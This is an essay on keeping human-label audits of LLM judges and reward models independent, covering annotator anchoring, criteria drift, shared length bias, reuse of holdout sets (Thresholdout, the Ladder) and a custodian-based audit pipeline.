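In *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026), the judge influenced the human labels used to check it, even though the researchers split their labels carefully. They tested whether language models treat countries even-handedly by describing the same military incident twice, with the two countries' roles swapped. A judge then rated how differently the model treated the countries, from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions, such as loaded language.

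To develop the judge, 20 annotators each reviewed ten pairs of responses alongside scores from an earlier version of it (Claude Opus 4.5 with a different prompt). They agreed with 80.6% of the 1,000 scores, disagreed with 15.6% and were unsure about the rest. If an annotator agreed, the earlier judge's score became the human label. Otherwise, a Claude-based assistant converted the annotator's written reason into a corrected label where it could, and the researchers checked the result.

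The team revised the prompt using 20 pairs and held out the other 179 until the prompt was final. They then compared Claude with GLM-4.7, a judge from another company, and ran a separate study in which two annotators scored 50 pairs without seeing any judge's output. The table gives weighted kappa, with 95% intervals where the paper reports them.

| Human labels | Claude Opus 4.5 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
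| Held-out labels, made after seeing the earlier scores (179 pairs) | 0.74 (0.68 to 0.78) | 0.64 (0.57 to 0.69) |
| The 132 of those labels that annotators corrected | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Blind labels, all 50 pairs | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Blind labels, the 25 pairs drawn at random | 0.69 (0.34 to 0.81) | 0.66 |

On the held-out labels, 99% of Claude's scores and 97% of GLM-4.7's were within one point of the human label. Abboud and colleagues warn that these labels inflate agreement for any judge that resembles the earlier judge. They note that GLM-4.7 does better than Claude on the corrected labels, where the earlier scores had the least influence, and consider this consistent with inflated agreement for Claude.

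I think the reversal is weak evidence for that. With 132 labels, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.08, so a gap of 0.05 could easily be chance. The corrected labels are also a selected subset, because they include only cases where a person disagreed with the earlier Claude judge. A judge that repeated all the earlier scores would match every label the annotators had accepted and miss every one they had changed, so Claude would tend to do badly on this subset even if the earlier scores had influenced nobody. The subset also leaves out any errors the annotators did not notice.

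The blind labels are a better guide. Claude's lead is 0.03 on the random blind pairs, compared with 0.10 on the anchored labels. The smaller lead is consistent with inflation, but 25 pairs are too few to measure it, and the two studies used different annotators and responses. The other 25 blind pairs were those on which the two judges disagreed most, which explains the lower figures for all 50. Claude still led on the blind labels, so anchoring probably exaggerated its lead without creating it. Abboud and colleagues used the anchored labels only to develop and select judges, and used the blind ones for validation. But they picked GLM-4.7 from several candidates by its agreement with anchored labels, which could have favoured a candidate that scores like Claude.

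### Rubrics that change during grading

Annotators who never see a judge's verdict can still change their standards as they work. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls this criteria drift. In the study, nine developers graded a language model's attempts to extract named entities, such as people and companies, from tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of mistake, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most were. One of these two twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades.

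Labels from before and after such a change can't be combined in one audit as they are. Suppose the developer grades 100 outputs under "all" and another 100 under "most", and 20% of the outputs in each set fail the first rule but pass the second. A judge that perfectly applies the new rule matches 80% of the old labels and 100% of the new ones, or 90% overall. A judge that perfectly applies the old rule also scores 90%, so the developer can't tell from the combined figure which judge follows the current rubric.

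The simplest remedy is to finalize the rubric and then relabel the older items without showing annotators the previous labels. If that is too expensive, the developer can relabel a random sample. If none of 50 sampled labels changes, the share of all older labels that would change is probably below 6%, and the old labels may be good enough. If the rubric change only adds a criterion that annotators grade separately, their labels for the other criteria remain valid.

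Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because people adapt them to the outputs they see. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar changes and raises the question of how much they reflect genuine drift rather than reactions to particular outputs. If they are reactions, a rubric refined on one model's outputs may be a poor fit for the next model's.

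A rubric can also drift towards the judge. If a developer reads the disagreements, decides that the judge was right about some of them and rewrites the rubric to match, agreement will rise without any change to the judge. The new rubric may well be better, but the items that prompted it now belong to the tuning set. The audit needs other items, which people label under the final rubric without seeing the judge's verdicts.

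### Errors that annotators share

Blind labels on new items under a fixed rubric still cannot reveal an error that the annotators and the evaluator share. Suppose every annotator prefers a longer but worse response on 10% of comparisons and the better response on the rest. An evaluator that has learned this habit from their labels agrees with 100% of fresh labels, although it picks the better response only 90% of the time. An evaluator that always picks the better response looks worse because it agrees with only 90% of the labels. Reserving some annotators for the audit doesn't help if they have the same habit.

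Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, provide a way to test this argument. They tested reward models on 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and included a baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, which in effect picks the longer response. They also tested all the models on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, using answer keys and programs to identify the correct one. Guessing would score 50% on either test.

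| Evaluator | Agreement with people's votes | Picks the correct answer | Agreement when people chose the shorter response |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaiveVerbosityModel | 59.8% | 46% | 6.1% |
| Skywork 27B (2024) | 56.6% | 56% | 54.5% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 59.3% | 61% | 62.7% |
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 69% | 55.8% |

The length rule agreed with the human voters more often than two reward models did, but it picked the correct answer less often than random guessing would. An audit based only on overall agreement with these voters would rank it above both models.

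The last column shows that the argument has limits. People chose the longer response in roughly 60% of these comparisons, whereas the baseline nearly always does. An auditor with fresh labels can detect this difference by looking separately at cases where people preferred the shorter response. Only the part of the bias that people share stays hidden. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used pairs of responses built to isolate features such as length, and found that preference models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. An evaluator can also exaggerate a very weak tendency in its training data. In the preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, the chosen responses averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940.

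To find the bias an evaluator shares with its human labellers, an auditor needs a standard that doesn't come from those labellers, such as an answer key, a program's tests or experts with more time. *One Bias After Another* uses maths questions because a correct answer can be short or long. It defines a reward model as biased only if length changes its scores between equally correct answers, so a general tendency to score longer answers higher doesn't count.

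But if the evaluator is meant to predict what these people prefer, and they prefer longer answers, it makes no error by preferring them too. Frick, Li and colleagues offer some support for this in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*. They trained chat models with nine reward models and had the public vote on the results. A reward model's agreement with human preferences predicted those votes better than its ability to pick correct answers did. Nine models are a small sample, but a company that wants a popular chatbot has reason to audit against its users' preferences, including any preference for longer answers.

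The reply works for a claim about preferences but not for a claim about accuracy. A developer who reports that an evaluator "agrees with users 67% of the time" needs only the users' labels, but one who says it "identifies the better answer" also needs the outside standard. The distinction also matters when judging repairs to an evaluator. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which two methods of reducing length bias lowered agreement with human preferences. Some of that drop reflected a real decline, because the repaired models failed more often on prompts where people wanted a longer response. But removing an error that the evaluator shares with people would also lower agreement, so an audit using the same people's labels cannot distinguish a good repair from a bad one.

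Even for preferences, the reply applies only to responses like those people have labelled. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites evidence that training a chat model on human feedback greatly amplifies a slight length skew in the labels. The chatbot may then write answers much longer than any in the audit set. People who preferred the longer of two answers of moderate length may not like these, and the developer would need labels on the new responses to find out.

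## Keeping an audit set independent over repeated use

New items, blind labels and a fixed rubric give a developer an independent audit of the first evaluator they measure. The second evaluator is usually a revision of the first, made after the developer has seen its score. If one prompt scores 74% and the next scores 77%, the developer keeps the second and builds on it, which means the audit labels helped choose the prompt. After enough rounds, the audit set has become a tuning set, even if no developer has read any of its labels.

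Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, recommend keeping test data in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Most teams need more than one audit, so they need to know how quickly an audit set loses its independence with reuse and how to slow that loss.

### What a developer can learn from scores alone

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a way to fit hidden labels using only reported scores. Suppose an audit set has 300 comparisons, and a developer submits 200 lists of random verdicts. About half of the lists score above 50%, and by luck these average 52.3%. The developer then combines these above-average lists by taking their majority verdict on each item. The combined list agrees with about 68% of the audit labels, but the same procedure would match only 50% of labels on new items. Picking the single best list, as in the earlier example of the best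 of 50 prompts, would have given about 58% agreement on the audit set.

Picking the best of k submissions inflates the audit score by an amount that grows roughly with √(log k / n), where n is the number of audit labels. Combining the submissions inflates it much faster, with √(k/n). An honest developer follows a procedure similar to combining random verdicts when they try many small prompt edits and merge all those that raised the audit score.

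Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who makes this mistake in good faith. The analyst had 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 features, none of them related to the labels. She kept features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier's accuracy was over 63% on both sets, though no classifier could beat 50% on new data.

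### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose putting a program between the analyst and the holdout data. They call it Thresholdout. Applied to an evaluator, it works like this:

1. The developer submits a frozen evaluator, and the program computes its agreement on the tuning set and on the audit set.
2. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the program returns the tuning figure. It adds random noise to the threshold, so the developer can't work out exactly where the cut-off lies.
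3. If they differ by more, the program returns the audit figure with some random noise added, and takes one off a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

If an evaluator scores 82% on the tuning set and 80% on the audit set, the developer sees 82%. If it scores 90% and 80%, the developer sees the audit score plus noise, such as 80.7%, and a budget of 5 falls to 4. The developer therefore learns little about the audit set unless the evaluator has overfitted. The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit how much any one record can affect a published result. If no single label has much effect on the reported scores, the developer can't use them to fit individual labels.

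Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true value until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of audit labels, as long as few of the questions expose overfitting. In the simulation with useless features, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%.

For 50 evaluators, a budget of 5, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, the proof requires about 25 million audit labels, far more than any human audit has. The simulation worked well with 10,000, but it used looser settings than the proof requires. With 500 tuning labels and 500 audit labels, an evaluator with 80% agreement and no overfitting would still show a gap of more than 4 points between the two sets about 11% of the time. Similar evaluators would tend to show the same gap on the same items, so they could use up the whole budget.

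### Counting the possible histories

A second argument by Dwork and colleagues works better for small audits. If earlier audits could have returned H different combinations of answers, the developer could have arrived at no more than H different evaluators for the next audit. The probability that the developer's chosen evaluator gets a badly misleading score is therefore at most H times the small probability for an evaluator fixed in advance.

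The table applies this to 683 independent labels, agreement near 80% and up to six audits. The margins use the normal approximation and allow for every evaluator the developer could have reported.

| What the developer hears | Evaluators that could be reported | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Only one audit takes place | 1 | ±3.0 points |
| "Fail" until the first "pass", then auditing stops | 6 | ±4.0 points |
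| "Pass" or "fail" after each audit, and auditing continues | 63 | ±5.1 points |
| The score to the nearest whole point, and auditing continues | about 10 billion | about ±11 points |

Stopping at the first pass is so effective because a sixth audit can happen only after five fails. The developer could therefore have listed all six evaluators in advance. This holds only if the developer learns nothing about the audit set beyond the pass-or-fail answers. The last row is a worst case that ordinary developers would not approach, since they can't exploit every digit of every score. Still, replacing scores with pass-or-fail answers takes no extra effort and removes most of the risk.

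### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards, where participants want to know their best score so far. It follows three rules:

1. Compute the new submission's score on the hidden labels.
2. If it beats the best reported score by more than a set step, report the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
3. Otherwise, report the old best score again.

One version of the Ladder automatically sets the step to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. Suppose the current judge matches 400 of 500 audit labels, or 80.0%. A revised judge matches 405, and exactly one of the two judges is right on 40 items. The gain of 1.0 point is smaller than the standard error of about 1.3 points, so the Ladder reports 80.0% again, and the developer can't build on a gain that may be luck. If the next revision matches 410, with a similar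 number of differing items, the gain is 2.0 points and the Ladder reports 82.0%.

Blum and Hardt prove that, for the version with a fixed step, the error in the reported best score grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whatever strategy the participant uses. The automatic version has no such proof, but it withstood their attack in an experiment with 4,000 labels, while an ordinary leaderboard became badly biased. They also reran 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a machine learning competition site. The Ladder's ranking was very close to the original, so using it would have made little difference to honest participants.

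The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score, and it too is weak for small sets. With 683 labels and ten submissions, the bound allows an error of more than 30 points. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. If several teams in a company use the same audit set and share what they learn from it, the company should count their queries together.

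### Why heavily reused test sets have held up

Researchers had reused some public test sets for years before anyone checked how much damage this had done. Recht and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) built new test sets for the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, closely following the original procedures. Accuracy was 3% to 15% lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11% to 14% lower on the new ImageNet test set.

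The results suggest that overfitting did not cause those drops. The models kept almost exactly the same order, and each point gained on the old test set came with a gain of more than a point on the new one. If researchers had improved their scores by fitting the old test images, later gains should have been smaller on the new images. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder.

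Also in 2019, Roelofs and colleagues looked for the same problem in about a hundred Kaggle competitions. They compared scores on the test data that participants had queried with scores on fresh data from the same source, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). Blum and Hardt had suggested in 2015 that people who use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect running the Ladder by hand, which could explain this result.

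This evidence is only partly reassuring for an audit with a few hundred human labels. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* notes that machine learning test sets usually have at least 10,000 items. At 80% agreement, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points with 10,000 labels and 2.3 with 300, so choosing an evaluator by its score on the smaller set means selecting on nearly six times as much noise. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical results showing that reuse also does less harm when there are many classes. ImageNet has 1,000, whereas a comparison between two responses has two.

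More recent studies also find modest effects. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* found that in about 60% of searches for the best training settings, the final setting did at least as well on new data as every setting the search had previously preferred. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on two image benchmarks and three language tasks. They chose the best of up to 30 random settings, using either separate validation data or the test set itself. Choosing on the test set reliably raised the test score once they had tried about 3 settings on four of the benchmarks and about 15 on CIFAR-10. The gain was often small compared with other sources of noise, and rankings barely changed when every model had the same advantage.

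They drew the settings at random, so their design leaves out what worries auditors most, which is earlier test scores influencing which settings are tried next. Stable rankings are also less useful to an auditor than to a researcher comparing models. If ten judges all look 4 points better than they are, a developer can still choose the best one, but the published agreement figure is 4 points too high.

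The closest evidence for small audits is Hu and Tang's experiment on prompt rewriting, where selection on 256 items inflated scores by 1 to 5 points. Ordinary reuse of a few hundred labels therefore probably inflates scores by a few points, which is about as large as the margin of error usually reported for an audit.

### Sealing the labels until the plan is fixed

A developer can avoid this problem by deciding everything before looking at the audit labels. In October 2026, Han and Kim did this in *Agreement Without Alignment*, which tested whether rewriting the parts of a rubric that judges disagree about brings the judges' scores closer to people's. Their five judges scored news summaries, medical conversations and chatbot dialogues from three public benchmarks.

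They split the items by source article or conversation, using 20% to find the disputed clauses and 80% to evaluate the rewritten rubrics. Before evaluation, they recorded their hypotheses, measures and tests, then sealed the rubrics, judge settings and sample in a file. They published part of the file's hash, a code that changes if anyone alters the file. They extracted the human labels for the evaluation items only after publishing it, and never extracted the labels for the other 20%.

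Their log of changes gives the date and reason for each departure from the original plan, so readers can decide whether the changes matter. For example, before any evaluation, they replaced a judge that failed a format check and relaxed another check after one judge gave a good and a bad response the same score.

On the news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, but their correlation with expert ratings did not detectably change. Of the study's six rubrics, the one that correlated best with the experts was a control in which the editing model had rewritten randomly chosen clauses (0.516, compared with 0.501 for the original rubric). A team that chose its comparisons after seeing the labels could have presented this rubric as a successful new method, but Han and Kim had already designated it a control in their plan.

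The seal depends on trust because Han and Kim registered the plan themselves rather than with an outside registry. All the human labels were already public, so they could have looked at the labels early. The news summaries may also have been in some judges' training data. An outside custodian and newly collected labels would remove most of these doubts.

### Controlling access over many audits

Makers of medical software face the same problem, since test cases are expensive and products change often. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses it in *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022), its nonbinding guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in medical scans. The FDA discourages companies from reusing test data because the software may become tuned to the test set, but it sets out controls for companies that do.

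FDA recommends that the company draw each test set at random from a larger collection that keeps growing, and set a small, fixed limit on how often it uses any one case. A firewall should keep the developers away from the test data, so they see only summary results. FDA also recommends logging who accessed the data, under what conditions and with what results, including results the company never reported. The company should retire cases from outdated equipment.

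Finally, the company should report the evaluator's performance separately on reused and fresh cases. A higher score on the reused cases would suggest that the evaluator has been tuned to them. With audit sets of a few hundred labels, this check can detect tuning only when it is severe. Suppose the company draws 300 labels at random from a pool of 1,000 for one audit, then draws 300 from the same pool for the next. About 90 labels in the second draw will be reused and 210 will be fresh. If the evaluator agrees with the human labels 80% of the time, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 5 points.

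Competitions keep participants from seeing the test labels by holding them on their own servers. In 2024 LMSYS, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, ran a Kaggle contest to predict which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, the same task a reward model performs. Participants received more than 55,000 labelled conversations, and the organisers kept a hidden test set of 25,000 (LMSYS, 2024). Kaggle usually shows participants their scores on one part of the test set and uses the rest for the final ranking, so participants can't tune their models to the labels that decide the result.

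Golubev, in *Chatbot Arena Human Preference Predictions*, recalls "a significant shake-up" in the final ranking, which left his team in 33rd place. He does not report a leak, which is one possible cause of a shake-up. Other possible causes are chance differences between closely matched entries and tuning to the visible scores. Organisers of such contests can start again with fresh votes. WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, hosted a follow-up contest from November 2024 to February 2025, and the contest announcement mentions contamination and leakage as problems with static test sets.

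### A pipeline for 2,000 new labels

The size of an audit set depends on the precision the developer needs. For a 95% margin of h around an agreement rate A, the number of independent labels is

m = 1.96² × A(1 − A) / h².

At 80% agreement, an audit needs 246 labels for a margin of ±5 points, 683 for ±3 and 1,537 for ±2. If each question has two labels whose results have a correlation of 0.3, the audit needs 30% more labels, which raises the number for ±3 points to 888. Measuring the error rate for one type of response also takes more labels. If 20% of the responses in a 683-label audit are unacceptable, only about 137 labels can be used to measure how often the judge catches them. If the judge's true catch rate is 60%, the margin is ±8 points.

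Suppose a developer can afford 2,000 labels, each on a pair of responses to a different question. The developer could use 1,071 for tuning, 246 for interim audits and 683 for the final audit.

1. A custodian who does not work on the judge groups near copies of questions and assigns whole groups at random to the three sets, before anyone reads or labels the items. If the judge has to predict the preferences of new people, the custodian also assigns different annotators to the audit sets.
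2. The developers write down the rubric, the measure of agreement, the pass mark and the maximum number of audits. They give a dated copy to someone outside the team.
3. Annotators label all 2,000 items without seeing any judge's verdict. The custodian keeps both audit sets, including the text of the items.
4. The developers use the 1,071 tuning labels however they like. They can read them, search for prompts, fine-tune on them or cross-fit.
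5. When they want an outside check, they send the custodian a frozen judge to test on the 246 interim labels. The custodian logs each request and refuses any beyond the agreed limit, say five. These scores will gradually become too high, but they don't enter the final figure.
6. The developers submit one finished judge for the final audit. The custodian runs it on the 683 labels and reports whether it passed. If it passes, the custodian releases the agreement figure and the auditing stops.
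7. If it fails, the developers hear only that it failed, and can try again up to the limit. With a limit of six attempts, the margin is ±4.0 points instead of ±3.0, and the plan should say so from the start.
8. After a pass, or once the attempts run out, the custodian releases both audit sets for tuning the next version. That version needs a new final audit set.

*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends the same kind of rotation for benchmark competitions, with each test set becoming a validation set after its round. Once developers have read the labels, the set can't be used as an audit set again.

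The custodian runs the judge, so the developers never need to see the audit items. If the judge is a commercial model, its provider will still receive the text of the items. The custodian should check that the provider won't train on that text, and should never send the labels.

### What an audit report should disclose

Readers need to know what the agreement figure measures and how many chances the developers had to improve it. The table shows an invented report on a judge that passed on its third attempt under this pipeline.

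| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | Model version, prompt 14 and tie rule, all frozen on 3 March |
| Audit items | 683 comparisons from February's traffic, one per question |
| Separation from tuning | Split by question before labelling, with near copies grouped |
| Annotators | 12 contractors who labelled no tuning items |
| What annotators saw | The rubric and both responses, but no judge verdicts |
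| Result | 80.4% agreement, 95% interval 76.4% to 84.4%, kappa 0.61 |
| Agreement between people | 86% on 150 items that two people labelled |
| Earlier use of these labels | Two audits; developers heard "fail" both times |
| Other audits | Four on a separate interim set, with scores attached |
| Changes to the plan | One, on 20 February, before the first final audit |

Developers are more likely to leave out the number of earlier audits than any other entry, and readers can't work it out from the rest of the report. The interval uses the wider margin because the plan allowed six attempts. Developers who used a public benchmark should also disclose what they know about the judge's training data and how many versions they scored on the benchmark before choosing one.

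### Whether a small team can afford it

The labels account for most of the cost. Han and Kim's evaluation required 129,770 judge-model requests and cost $237. If a person takes five minutes to label a comparison, 246 labels take about 20 hours, 683 take about 57 hours, and all 2,000 take about 167 hours.

A team that can afford only 300 labels could use 246 for the audit and keep 54 for working on the prompt. That split is often sensible for an off-the-shelf judge that needs only a few corrections, but 54 labels are too few for fine-tuning. An audit with 100 labels has a margin of about ±8 points, which is enough to reject a poor judge but not to separate 78% from 82%. With 246 labels the margin is about ±5 points, and narrowing it to ±3 takes another 437 labels, which are worth buying only if the result might fall near the pass mark. If a judge scores 90% and the pass mark is 75%, the 246-label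 audit is enough.

Small teams can also reuse labels for decisions that don't need an exact figure. Evidence from image benchmarks and Kaggle suggests that a reused set can often still show which of two versions is better if the difference is clear. The team can then spend its remaining budget on fresh labels for the version it wants to publish.

The custodian can be a colleague from another project, or a script that logs each request and returns only "pass" or "fail". This takes a few hours to set up. The team can use each batch of labels to audit the current judge, and then to help build the next one. The main drawback is that the team has to wait one version longer to learn from the labels.
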